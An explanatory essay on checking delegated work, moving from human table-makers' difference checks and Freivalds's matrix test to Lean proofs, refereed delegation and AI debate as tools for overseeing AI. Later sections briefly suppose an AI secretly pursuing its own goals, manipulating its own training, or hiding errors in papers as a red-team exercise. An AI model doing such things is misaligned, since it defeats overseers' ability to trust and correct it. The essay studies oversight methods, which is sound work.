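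Frank Verzuh of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives the general rule in IBM's *Proceedings, Scientific Computation Forum 1948* (1950). An error of size *E* in one table entry changes *n* + 1 of the *n*th differences, by *E* times the coefficients of (*a* − *b*)ⁿ. Verzuh used a punched-card machine to take differences at a rate of 1,500 an hour. The machine also rebuilt each entry from its differences, and a second machine printed an asterisk wherever the rebuilt entry differed from the original. This let Verzuh tell mistakes in the subtraction from mistakes in the table.

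The differences of most functions never reach exactly zero, but high enough differences usually become very small over a short stretch of the table. Gertrude Blanch told the same meeting that table-makers could generally recognise an error from its pattern in high differences, such as the sixth, and pull out the card that contained it. She recommended taking differences at important stages of a calculation, so that later steps would not use a wrong number.

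### Errors that are too small or too smooth

Rounding limits how small an error the comparer can find. A correctly rounded entry can be off by half a unit in its last decimal place. A fourth difference combines five entries with weights that, ignoring signs, are 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. These total 16, so rounding alone can contribute as much as 8 units. A one-unit error in a single entry changes the fourth differences by at most 6 units, so the comparer can easily miss it.

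Errors of this size were common in print. *Mathematical Tables—Errata*, a journal column that listed mistakes in published tables, reports that the Ladd Observatory recalculated part of a book for navigators that was already in its sixth edition. The observatory found 2,892 wrong figures, but only 203 of them were off by two units or more. Most of the errors hardly mattered, though in theory the worst could have put a ship 4.4 nautical miles out of position.

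A large error can also go undetected if it varies smoothly. If every cube in the table is 1,000 too high, the differences are the same as in a correct table. If a worker multiplies every entry by a slightly wrong constant, the differences change in the same proportion and still look regular.

The column describes such an error in Earle Buckingham's *Manual of Gear Design* (1935), which includes a table for converting degrees to radians. One degree is 0.0174532925… radians, but the table-maker used 0.01745329 and dropped the remaining digits. Every step therefore fell short by the same tiny amount, and by 18 degrees the total shortfall was just over four and a half units in the eighth decimal place.

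An angle of 18 degrees is exactly π/10 radians, and a comparison with that value exposed the shortfall. The table-maker raised the last four entries up to 18 degrees by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, so that the differences would show no sudden jump, then went on adding the same wrong constant without looking for the cause. By 45 degrees, the entries were more than seven units too low. The adjustment would have made the table look fairly regular to anyone who checked only the differences.

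### Noon and midnight

Some smooth errors became visible when Nevil Maskelyne's comparer merged one worker's noon positions of the moon with another's midnight positions. The comparer then took differences six times, according to Mary Croarken's article for the Computer Conservation Society.

Suppose all the midnight values are one unit too high. The midnight list would pass a difference check on its own, because a constant error disappears at the first subtraction. In the merged list, the same error affects every other entry. Each round of subtraction after the first doubles the error, so the sixth differences alternate between 32 units too high and 32 too low. The comparer can recognise this regular pattern more easily than a single disturbance of the same size.

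The arrangement also saved labour, because nobody calculated the same position twice. Each worker's results served as a check on the other's. Letters between the human computers show that they also used differences to check their own work.

### Testing 100,000 logarithms

The Mathematical Tables Project combined several checks for its 1941 table of natural logarithms. Its workers first took differences of the 20-place logarithms on their worksheets. The printed table would stop at the 16th place, and a mistake of one unit there is 10,000 units in the 20th, far too large to be confused with rounding error.

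They then rounded the entries to 16 places and took differences again. This coarser test could miss a one-unit rounding mistake, but it could find larger mistakes people had made in rounding or copying. Table-makers had good reason to check after each stage. Milton Abramowitz, who had worked on the project, told the IBM meeting that a typewriter controlled by punched cards had made only one error in 35,000 ten-digit numbers, and that he still wanted to test the typed pages.

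Differences could also reveal mistakes that duplicate calculation would miss. Suppose the old table the project relied on had given the wrong logarithm for 193. Two people calculating the logarithm of 10,036, which is 4 × 13 × 193, would both have used the wrong figure, and their answers would have agreed. The next number, 10,037, is prime, and its logarithm came from averaging those of its neighbours, so it would have been off by half as much. But the logarithms of 10,035 and 10,038 do not depend on 193 and would have been right, so the differences would have shown a sudden break.

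Checking by fourth differences took four subtractions per entry, while calculating most of the logarithms had taken only one addition. Adding the same numbers again would have been quicker, but it would have repeated any error in those numbers. For the moon's position, by contrast, six subtractions were very little work compared with calculating an entry.

The remaining tests used sums of ten entries. Each logarithm in the third and fourth volumes should be 4 ln 10 smaller than the logarithm of the matching whole number in the first two, so a sum of ten should be smaller by 40 ln 10, or about 92.1034. The comparer could therefore test ten subtractions at once by comparing the two sums.

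This test would have missed two errors that cancelled out, or two entries in the wrong order, although differences would probably have revealed both. It also could not show whether the original logarithms were right, because an error in ln 2,805 would have carried over unchanged to ln 0.2805 and left the gap between the sums correct.

The project checked its natural logarithms against A. J. Thompson's *Logarithmetica Britannica*, a separately calculated table of logarithms to base 10. Multiplying a base-10 logarithm by ln 10 gives the natural logarithm of the same number. The project's staff added Thompson's values in groups of ten, so a single multiplication tested ten entries. They compared the logarithms of numbers from 10,000 to 100,000, except those between 20,000 and 30,000, which Thompson had not yet published. About 8,000 multiplications covered some 80,000 entries.

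Roegel reports that the comparison found no error in either table. This is strong evidence that both are correct, because a smooth error in one would have shown up unless the other had a matching one. If the comparison came last, as Roegel's account suggests, it is also evidence that the project's own checks had already caught the mistakes in those entries.

### Sums with a known answer

A comparer can sometimes check a table without a second one to compare it with. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Before computers, there were these humans*, Mary Clem, who had only a high-school education, developed a system of "zero checks" at the Iowa State Statistical Lab. A zero check is a sum that comes to zero if all the other figures are right. Clem thought she noticed these sums, which others had often overlooked, because she had no training as a mathematician.

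Averages provide a simple example, because the differences between a set of numbers and their average always add up to zero. The average of 3, 5 and 10 is 6, and the differences are −3, −1 and 4. If a worker gets the average wrong or makes a mistake in one of the subtractions, the sum will no longer be zero. But the check can't detect a mistake in copying the original numbers. If someone copies the 10 as 13, the average becomes 7, the differences become −4, −2 and 6, and the sum is still zero.

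A similar check would have worked on the table of gear ratios in Buckingham's manual, which lists fractions as decimals. Many of the fractions form pairs that add up to 1. The manual gives 38/107 as 0.35513919 and 69/107 as 0.64485981. These add up to 0.99999900, so at least one of them is wrong. *Mathematical Tables—Errata* lists 27 errors and omissions in this table and points out that adding the pairs would have revealed all of them.

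The check works only if the two decimals are calculated separately. If a worker gets 69/107 by subtracting 38/107 from 1, the two will add up to 1 even if both are wrong. Checking answers against a rule that workers used to produce them can catch slips in applying the rule, but is otherwise a poor test.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

The manual also lists 5,183 as a prime number, but one multiplication, 71 × 73, shows that it is not. Finding those factors takes longer, because someone who tries the primes in order reaches 71 only on the twentieth attempt. To show by the same method that a number of this size is prime, they would have to try all twenty. There may therefore be a quick way to check one answer to a question but not the opposite answer.

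In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product of two matrices, or grids of numbers, with far less work than calculating it. To find one entry in the product of grids A and B, a worker multiplies each number in a row of A by the matching number in a column of B and adds the results. If each grid has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the product has a million entries, and each takes 1,000 multiplications, for a total of a billion.

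Suppose someone claims that the product is a grid called C. Freivalds's test has four steps:

1. Choose a random list *r* of zeros and ones, with one number for each column of C.
2. Multiply B by *r*, which adds up the columns of B that have a one in the list.
3. Multiply A by the resulting column of numbers.
4. Multiply C by *r* and compare the answer with the one from step 3.

If C is right, the two answers always match. For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but a worker has written 21 for the last number. There are four possible lists:

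| Random list *r* | A × (B × *r*) | C × *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | match |
| 1, 0 | 4, 10 | 4, 10 | match |
| 0, 1 | 10, 20 | 10, 21 | error found |
| 1, 1 | 14, 30 | 14, 31 | error found |

The test finds this error half the time, and it does at least as well on larger grids and other errors. To see why, we can pick any wrong entry in C and hold constant every number in *r* except the one for that entry's column. Changing that number from zero to one changes the gap between the two answers by the size of the error. The gap can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices shows that C is wrong.

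Twenty tests, each with a new random list, reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to less than one in a million. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) reports that one test takes three multiplications of a matrix by a single column. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, that is three million ordinary multiplications, so twenty tests take 60 million, compared with a billion to recompute the product by the standard method. Large matrices can be multiplied faster, but according to *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025), the running time of the best known method still grows roughly as *n*^2.37, where *n* is the number of rows, while the time for the test grows as *n*².

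The test depends on choosing the columns at random. Engineers sometimes check a grid by its row and column totals, but many combinations of errors leave those totals unchanged. For example, a worker could add 1 to two opposite corners of a two-by-two grid and subtract 1 from the other two. In Freivalds's test, nobody knows which columns the comparer will add until the answer is in, so the one-in-a-million figure applies to every possible wrong answer, including one designed to pass. It applies whether one worker or a thousand produced the grid, even if they all made the same mistake.

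Running a language model involves a great deal of matrix arithmetic, and *Maverick* (2026) uses Freivalds's test to help people check that arithmetic when another computer has done it. The test saves no work when multiplying a matrix by a single column, because checking the answer then takes as much work as computing it. A successful test also shows only that the computer did the model's arithmetic correctly, and correct arithmetic will reproduce anything false that the model has learned.

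The computer scientist Manuel Blum developed a general theory of such checks. *Lecture 10*, a set of UC Davis course notes, defines a program checker by two conditions. If a program is right on every input, the checker must always accept its answers. If the program's answer to the current input is wrong, the checker must reject it with very high probability. People can use the checker without proving the whole program correct, but accepting one answer doesn't guarantee that the next is right.

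Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, also require the checker to be substantially faster than the program, so that it can't just solve the problem again. Rerunning the program would be a poor check anyway, because a faulty program will usually make the same mistake again. The course notes give another reason to separate the two jobs, which is that the fastest ways to multiply matrices need complicated code that is more likely to contain mistakes, while the checker can stay simple. A weak overseer needs a check like this, which doesn't require understanding how a more capable system found the answer.

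### Proofs that a computer can check

People overseeing AI can check mathematical proofs this way. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that they can sometimes "blow up". TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, more than anyone could have looked through.

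OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a fairly small program called the kernel checks that it does. The kernel has no rules specific to fluids and applies the same rules to every proof. Because it checks only the finished proof, the result doesn't depend on how many of the agents were wrong along the way or whether they shared the same misconceptions.

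This is a stronger check than table-makers usually had. A wrong table can pass a difference check, but if the kernel works properly, it will reject any proof with a false or missing step. The people who judged arguments about film reviews for Ought did overlook missing steps.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim people wanted to prove, because ordinary symbols can have unexpected meanings in Lean. Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) include no negatives, so it defines 2 − 3 as 0 when 2 and 3 are natural numbers. The kernel will therefore accept a proof that subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one always gives 0. The proof is valid, but anyone who thought it was about ordinary subtraction would believe something false.

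The Navier–Stokes statement also needs careful reading. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's proof concerns a fluid under a smooth outside force. The official problem allows such a force, but a theorem about a fluid with no outside force would need a different formal statement. Someone told only that a computer had checked the proof would not know which statement it had checked.

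The statement and its definitions are much shorter than the proof, so the overseer has far less to read. But they may be the hardest part for a non-expert to judge. Knowing whether a line of Lean correctly defines a smooth force takes some knowledge of the subject, which the kernel cannot supply.

### Questions without a rule

Many tasks have rules that cover only part of what people want. Someone can quickly check that a school timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. Checking that no better timetable exists may be far harder, and deciding whether the timetable is good for the pupils requires judgement.

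An overseer who doesn't know the answer to a question may still know how two answers should be related. For example, one run of a model could estimate the probability that a project will succeed, and another the probability that it will fail. If the answers are 70 and 45 per cent, at least one is wrong, because they should add up to 100. But wrong answers can also pass, since 70 and 30 per cent add up to 100 and so do 20 and 80. As with Buckingham's fractions, the test is useless if the model gets one answer by subtracting the other from 100.

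Such rules may cover little of what makes a research plan sound. Suppose an AI system proposes to test whether a new fertiliser increases wheat yield by treating one field and leaving another untreated. An overseer can check that the budget adds up, that there is enough fertiliser for the field and that the dates are possible. The plan may pass all these checks and still be unsound. If the treated field lies at the bottom of a hill, where the soil is wetter, the extra water could increase the yield even if the fertiliser does nothing.

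No figure in the plan breaks a pattern, so the overseer has no sign of where the problem is or how serious it is, and has to think of asking about the soil. Other people or models can review the plan, but their agreement is weak evidence if none of their reviews covers the soil either. The overseer also cannot calculate the chance that a bad plan has passed, whereas a user of Freivalds's test can do so for a wrong matrix product.

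The overseer could carry out the plan and see what happens, but this would take a whole growing season and cost much more than writing the plan did. Even then, the trial might not reveal the mistake, because the overseer could attribute a higher yield to the fertiliser when it came from the field being wetter.

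## Putting the checked pieces back together

After the pieces of a task pass their checks, somebody has to combine them. This took little thought in a computing office, where clerks copied the entries in order and workers filled the gaps by interpolation.

The simplest kind of interpolation takes an average. Suppose a table gives the squares of 10 and 12 as 100 and 144, and a worker needs the square of 11. The average is 122, but the right answer is 121. Both entries are correct, so the error comes entirely from how the worker combined them. For squares, this error always equals the square of half the gap between the two numbers, so a planner can make it as small as necessary by putting the entries closer together. Averaging the squares of 10.9 and 11.1, for example, gives 121.01.

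Planners could not calculate copying and printing errors in advance like this.

### Errors after the check

Before a table was published, someone wrote out a clean copy of the worksheets for the printer, and a compositor set it in type. Digits could also come loose in the press, as they did in Vlacq's logarithms. Checking the worksheets could not catch errors introduced at any of these stages.

Babbage compiled his own table of logarithms from earlier ones, so the main risk was copying errors. His readers compared the proofs, number by number, with three other tables. The printer made the corrections, and the readers compared the new proofs with three tables again, one of which covered only the first 20,000 numbers. The printer then cast each page as a solid metal plate so the digits could not move. Four more comparisons followed, the last by a different set of readers.

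According to Lardner's article on the difference engine, the readers found 32 errors in the sheets they read just before the plates were cast, and eight more afterward. Those eight had either survived all the earlier comparisons or been introduced while the printer was correcting something else.

Corrections could also contain errors. One set of navigational tables from the Board of Longitude, the British body that promoted ways of finding a ship's position, came with a list of more than 1,100 errors. That list contained so many mistakes that it needed its own list of corrections.

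How many entries a mistake affects, and how badly, depends on the method that connects them. In the *Opus Palatinum*, a large collection of trigonometric tables published in 1596, the last nine digits of the first cotangent were wrong. Because of the way the table-makers calculated each entry, the error shrank slowly from one entry to the next and did not disappear until page 86. In de Prony's columns of differences, a tiny error in the top row could grow millions of times larger by the bottom of the page.

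The mathematician Bartholomaeus Pitiscus recalculated the 86 pages, and his corrected version appeared in 1607. But the old book had been in use across Europe for years, and few copies received the new pages. A later table-maker, Schulze, worked from an uncorrected copy in Berlin and reprinted the whole faulty section.

### One operation per person

At Los Alamos, the pieces of a calculation depended on each other much more than the entries in most tables did. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) describes the sheets that Mary Frankel, the hand-computing group's first supervisor, wrote for her staff. A sheet for averaging two numbers would have one line for where to find each number, another for adding them and another for dividing by two. For complicated operations, one person started the work and handed it to someone else.

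In March 1944 the laboratory tried a more extreme division of labour. It planned to use punched-card machines to simulate an implosion bomb, in which explosives crush the core inwards, and the scientists wanted to test the procedure before the machines arrived. They gave each human computer a desk calculator and a single operation. One person added, another multiplied and another cubed, and each passed the result on with an index card. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that this was much faster than having each person do every step, and that the group reached the speed predicted for the machines.

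Once the machines were running, the simulation followed a shock wave through the bomb in small time steps. For each step, operators ran a deck of punched cards through a cycle of about a dozen operations. When the shock wave reached a boundary between two materials, the arithmetic became too complicated for the machines. Lewis explains that human computers then took over until the wave crossed the boundary.

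People had to carry cards between machines, which created opportunities for mistakes. Even averaging two numbers took 11 operations on three machines. To catch typing errors, someone could retype a card's numbers on a machine called a verifier, which checked them against the holes already in the card. Only one surviving list of the laboratory's equipment includes a verifier, but Archer thinks the work would have required one.

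### Repairing part of a calculation

The operators originally corrected a mistake by going back and repeating the work from that point. Just before the first bomb test, they had about a month to finish a simulation and no time to repeat work.

The operators noticed that a mistake on one card affected only nearby cards in the next cycle. In Feynman's example, a mistake at card 39 in a deck of 50 affects cards 37 to 39, and a cycle later it affects cards 36 to 40. The operators made a small deck of about ten cards around the mistake and ran it with the right numbers while the full deck continued. The small deck moved through the machines faster, so it caught up, and the operators put the corrected cards back into the full deck.

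Some simple arithmetic shows why this worked. If a mistake spreads by one card in each direction every cycle, then after *t* cycles it affects

2*t* + 1

cards. Suppose someone makes a mistake on card 25 and the operators find it four cycles later. It has reached nine cards, from 21 to 29. Repeating all five cycles with the full deck would mean processing 250 cards, but a deck of ten needs only 50. The cards just outside the group are still right and can supply the numbers needed at its edges. If nobody had noticed the mistake for 25 cycles, however, it would have reached the entire deck.

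The simulation also tolerated small errors. Dust made the machines' electrical relays stick, and the operators had no time to correct every wrong digit. Lewis reports that the scientists deliberately chose a procedure that was "insensitive to small errors", so the operators corrected only the more significant digits.

The operators could repair part of the calculation only if they knew which cards depended on which. Blanch's adders in New York could work without such knowledge. Feynman says the Los Alamos operators began inventing better methods only after he got permission to tell them what the calculations were for.

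He was telling a good story many years later, and he may have given this talk too much credit. But Archer's records show that the group went from finishing less than one simulation a month to finishing 12 between April and July 1945. Much of the gain came from using cards of different colours to run up to three problems at once, so we can't tell from the records how much time the small decks saved.

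Mistakes are easiest to contain when each piece affects few others and somebody knows which ones. Most entries in a finished table of logarithms meet this condition, but the starting values do not, because many other entries are calculated from them.

### Summaries of summaries

When the pieces are judgements, it can be much harder to tell what depends on what. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) gives an early example from OpenAI. The researchers wanted to train a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels, using ratings from people who had not read them. A person needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to write a summary, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks the researchers used instead.

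A simple program divided each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book, which usually took four rounds. For context, the model was also given as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as would fit.

People first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained it to produce the kind people preferred. In the later rounds, people judged a summary only against the shorter summaries it was based on. If one of those was wrong, a summary that repeated the mistake would count as accurate.

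To test the summaries, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each one in full. These readers scored the summaries on a scale of 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15 per cent received a 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's average was well below the human average.

The summaries of whole books also scored lower than those from any single stage. Wu and colleagues explain that the final summary contains the errors from every level below it. Suppose each round has a 90 per cent chance of keeping an important fact. Each round would look fairly good on its own, but the fact would remain after all four rounds only about 66 per cent of the time.

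Some of the errors came from a lack of context. Given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, the model wrote that he was asking to marry her. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he was asking her to dance. Readers also complained that the model confused characters and that its summaries often missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president.

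A more serious problem can arise even when nobody makes a mistake at any stage. Wu and colleagues describe a novel in which love or resentment builds up through small details scattered over many chapters. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so good chapter summaries leave it out, and the final summary misses one of the book's main themes.

An overseer can trace a doubtful statement through the summaries to the original passage, much as the operators at Los Alamos traced an error to a card. Tracing can't reveal a missing theme, though, because there is no statement to start from. Wu and colleagues suggest letting the people who judge later summaries consult the book, which would help with contradictions and confusing passages. They did not try this, partly because their models could read only a few pages at a time. Consulting the book would also use up some of the time saved by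 splitting the work.

In a small side experiment, the researchers told the model at every level which question about the book to answer. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly this way, compared with 10 using the ordinary summaries. The model could keep a minor detail if the question made it important, but it had to go through the whole book again for each question.

This result conflicts somewhat with the experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, in which hiding the main question made a model's answers less biased. A worker who knows the question can tell which details matter, but can also slant the answer. Whoever designs the system has to decide whether missed details or slanted answers are the greater danger.

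Current models can read an entire novel at once, but the same kind of loss can occur whenever material is too long for one reader and each worker must decide what to pass on.

### Pieces that still need judgement

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a task where a bad summary could be much more dangerous. Some developers hope to have AI agents do most of the research on whether the next, more capable AI is safe. Somebody then has to combine all the studies into one estimate of how likely it is that the new system is secretly pursuing its own goals.

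Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. One reason is that some of the pieces will still need difficult judgements. For example, researchers sometimes train a small model to misbehave and then test whether they can detect the misbehaviour. Someone has to judge how much the results apply to a larger model that nobody trained to misbehave, and experts may disagree. If that judgement is wrong, any estimate that relies on the experiment could be wrong too.

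Factored cognition and similar proposals assume that one person can judge each small piece correctly. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful without this assumption if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole. They leave open how often this is true in safety research.

Their other objection applies even if every piece is judged correctly. The answers will usually be probabilities, and the probabilities of the pieces do not determine the probability of the whole.

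Suppose a conclusion requires ten claims to be true, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If they are always false together, it is 90 per cent. If no two are ever false together, one of them is always false, so the chance is zero. An overseer who correctly judged each claim's chance of being false would still need to know how the errors are related to choose between these figures.

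Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods do not solve this problem. Debate, for example, treats a claim as the conclusion of a logical argument, so the claim must be true if all the steps are. This works for a proof, but a body of uncertain evidence rarely settles a question so completely.

### Ten studies with one assumption

In the last example, it helped if the claims were false together, but this is a problem when several studies are supposed to support each other. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new AI is safe but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

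If each of ten independent studies has a 10 per cent chance of making an unsafe system look safe, the chance that all ten do so is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

Now suppose the ten studies share an assumption that is false 5 per cent of the time, and that all ten mislead whenever it is false. The chance that they all mislead is then at least 5 per cent, which is 500 million times higher than if they misled independently. Each study will still mislead 10 per cent of the time overall if it also misleads about 5 per cent of the time when the assumption is true.

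The difference matters most when an overseer has to decide what to believe. Suppose the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone studies it, and that a safe system always gets a good result. After a number of good results and no bad ones, the chance that the system is unsafe is:

| Good results | If the studies are independent | If they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
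| 2 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.8% |

If ten studies share an assumption, the second is useful but the other eight add almost nothing. Testing the assumption, or running one study that does not need it, would be a much better use of the money.

The copied tables of logarithms had a similar weakness, but they contained the same six wrong numbers, which revealed the copying once someone had the correct values. Studies that share an assumption may leave it unstated, and they may use different methods and report different figures, so there may be no matching mistakes to find. AI agents trained in the same way are especially likely to share assumptions, and the people who review their work may share blind spots with one another.

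Comparing the studies in pairs may not be enough either. Suppose two studies each mislead half the time, independently, and a third misleads whenever the first two both mislead or both get it right. Any two of the three are then independent, so someone who checks every pair will find nothing unusual. But all three mislead together a quarter of the time, when they would do so only an eighth of the time if all three were independent.

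The connections between pieces can also change. Many studies might correctly assume that an AI cannot manipulate its own training. If a later system learns to do this, all of those studies could become unreliable at the same time.

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes like these, and users of mathematical tables sent in corrections for decades. Bowkis and colleagues warn that waiting for such corrections may be too slow for AI, because developers could rely on a mistaken estimate and release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

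### Mapping or condensing the evidence

One possible remedy is to map the dependencies between claims. Engineers who assess the safety of other complex systems have proposed using Bayesian belief networks. In these diagrams, each point represents a claim and arrows show which claims affect which others, with probabilities attached.

In the ten-study example, arrows would run from the shared assumption to all ten studies. An overseer could see that the studies might fail together, and a computer could calculate the one-in-twenty risk. If someone later disproved the assumption, the arrows would also show which results to reconsider, much as the Los Alamos operators used a card's position to work out which other cards to rerun. But somebody first has to think of the assumption and estimate how likely it is to be false. If the network left it out, the overseer would be as overconfident as if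 they had treated the studies as independent.

Another approach is to reduce the amount of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could write a few new papers that capture the findings of a large collection, a process they call "compactification". A second agent would read only the new papers and try to predict the conclusions of the original ones. More accurate predictions would give the new papers a higher score. If the first agent just chose the most important existing papers, the overseer would have to trust its choice.

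With fewer papers, people would have more time to read each one closely and look for hidden assumptions. The score would not reveal these assumptions, because if all the original papers rely on the same false theory, new papers that rely on it could still predict their conclusions perfectly. The book summaries also suggest that a weak signal spread across many papers might disappear, although the score could discourage this if one of the original papers had drawn a conclusion from that signal.

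Bowkis and colleagues suggest compactification as a topic for future research and report no experiments on it. They also call for new oversight methods that account for correlations. To test these methods, researchers could give non-experts a problem whose answer experts already know and see whether the new methods help more than existing ones. In another test, one team would use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team, with its own AI help, would try to find them.

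They also propose testing whether AI agents can predict correlated events. For example, an agent could estimate how often two neighbouring rivers flood in the same week, and researchers could compare its estimate with the records. Rivers flood often enough that researchers would soon notice if an agent treated the floods as independent.

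## Settling a dispute by checking one step

When two sheets differed, a comparer could not tell which was wrong without redoing the calculation, which a weak overseer may not be able to do. If both workers recorded every step, the overseer can instead look for a step where the records begin to differ and check only that one.

### Halving the record

Suppose two machines each add the same sixteen numbers to a running total. A referee who has no time for sixteen additions asks both machines for their totals at a few points:

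| Total after step | First machine | Second machine | Where the dispute must lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 340 | 350 | steps 1 to 16 |
| 8 | 120 | 120 | steps 9 to 16 |
| 12 | 214 | 224 | steps 9 to 12 |
| 10 | 161 | 161 | steps 11 to 12 |
| 11 | 187 | 197 | step 11 |

The instruction for step 11 is to add 26. The referee adds 26 to 161, gets 187 and accepts the first machine's result.

Each question halves the part of the record still in dispute. After the machines have reported their results, a record of 16 steps takes 4 questions and a record of a million steps takes 20, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, built a system in which a weak computer hands its work to several servers it does not trust. Their method, called refereed delegation, gives the right answer as long as at least one server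 is honest, even if the weak computer does not know which one.

This works because an honest machine always reports true totals, so any total both machines agree on is true. The search ends at a step with a true total before it and two different totals after it, and the honest machine's total must be the right one. If the dishonest machine also reported a false total after step 8, the dispute would only move into the first eight steps.

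In a real program, each entry in the record would be the entire contents of a machine's memory. The machines therefore send a hash instead, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the data. Nobody can feasibly find two sets of data with the same hash, so a machine can't substitute different data after sending the hash.

De Prony's office could have settled some of its disputes this way. Comparing the two sheets from the top would have found the faulty addition that spoiled twelve pages of both manuscripts, and redoing that one sum would have shown who was right.

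The method needs an agreed list of steps, a common starting point and a referee who can do any single step correctly. It also needs a dispute, because if both machines make the same mistake, as the people who calculated the position of chi Cephei did, the referee has no disagreement to trace.

### Disputes over training a model

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning. Suppose a customer pays two companies to train the same model on the same data, but they deliver different models. The customer cannot afford to train a third.

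Verde first finds the training step at which the two companies' models diverged, then the first operation within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, on which they differ. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

Taking a fingerprint of a large model after every training step would be slow, so the companies save their work only at intervals. If a dispute arises, they retrain the disputed interval and save more often. With 20 saved points at each level, the retraining comes to

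1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + …

of the original work, or just over 5 per cent. The referee can look at all 20 fingerprints at once, which is quicker in practice than halving.

Honest companies can also get different results. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions matters. If a machine keeps only three digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000 because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Different chips often add in different orders, so the referee could mistake a harmless difference for cheating.

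Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of the operations, so that every machine gets exactly the same digits. The software made training and running a small Llama model about 60 per cent slower. Even with this slowdown and doing everything twice, the method takes far less computing than having one company produce a cryptographic proof that it did the work. Producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the work itself.

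The referee's task is harder when the work requires judgment, because two careful people can disagree about whether a study is well designed, and software can't make their answers match exactly.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea from checking a calculation to judging how good a model is. Someone who can question two powerful competitors, one of them honest, can assess the model more accurately and with less work than they could alone.

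### The debate game

Debate replaces the two records with two arguments. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to play the following game:

1. Two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and decides who said the most useful true things.
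4. The winner's gain is the loser's loss.

For example, the question might be where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind.

The debaters discuss the beaches in Bali or the weather in Alaska only if one of them thinks it would decide the matter. A full case for either destination would be a tree of points, replies and replies to replies. If each point rested on ten others and the tree had six levels below the top, there would be a million points at the bottom. The debaters follow a single path through the tree and reach the bottom in six moves.

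A judge can evaluate the whole tree by checking one path only because an opponent chose that path. Bob has a strong incentive to attack Alice's weakest point, so if that point holds, the others probably do too. A judge who picked a path at random would learn much less.

The same trick can settle questions that the judge could never work out. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks how many of them are no larger than 500. If she gives the correct number, 95, she has to claim 74 between 501 and 1,000, where there are 73. Bob chooses that half, and she has to split it again. She might claim 38 up to 750, which is one too many, and 36 above it, which is right. After about ten rounds, she is left claiming that a single number is prime, perhaps 713. The judge only has to check that her numbers add up at each round and that 713 is 23 × 31.

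### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to describe what the judge gains from an AI's help. They model the human judge as a program, *H*, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The program can answer easy questions alone. If an AI supplies an answer *x*, the program can also settle any question whose answer it can check.

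With two debaters, Alice chooses *x* and Bob chooses a reply *y*. Alice can win on a question *q* if there is some *x* that survives every possible reply, which mathematicians write as

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*).

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if that takes an astronomical amount of time. These include finding the best move in Go when the number of moves is limited.

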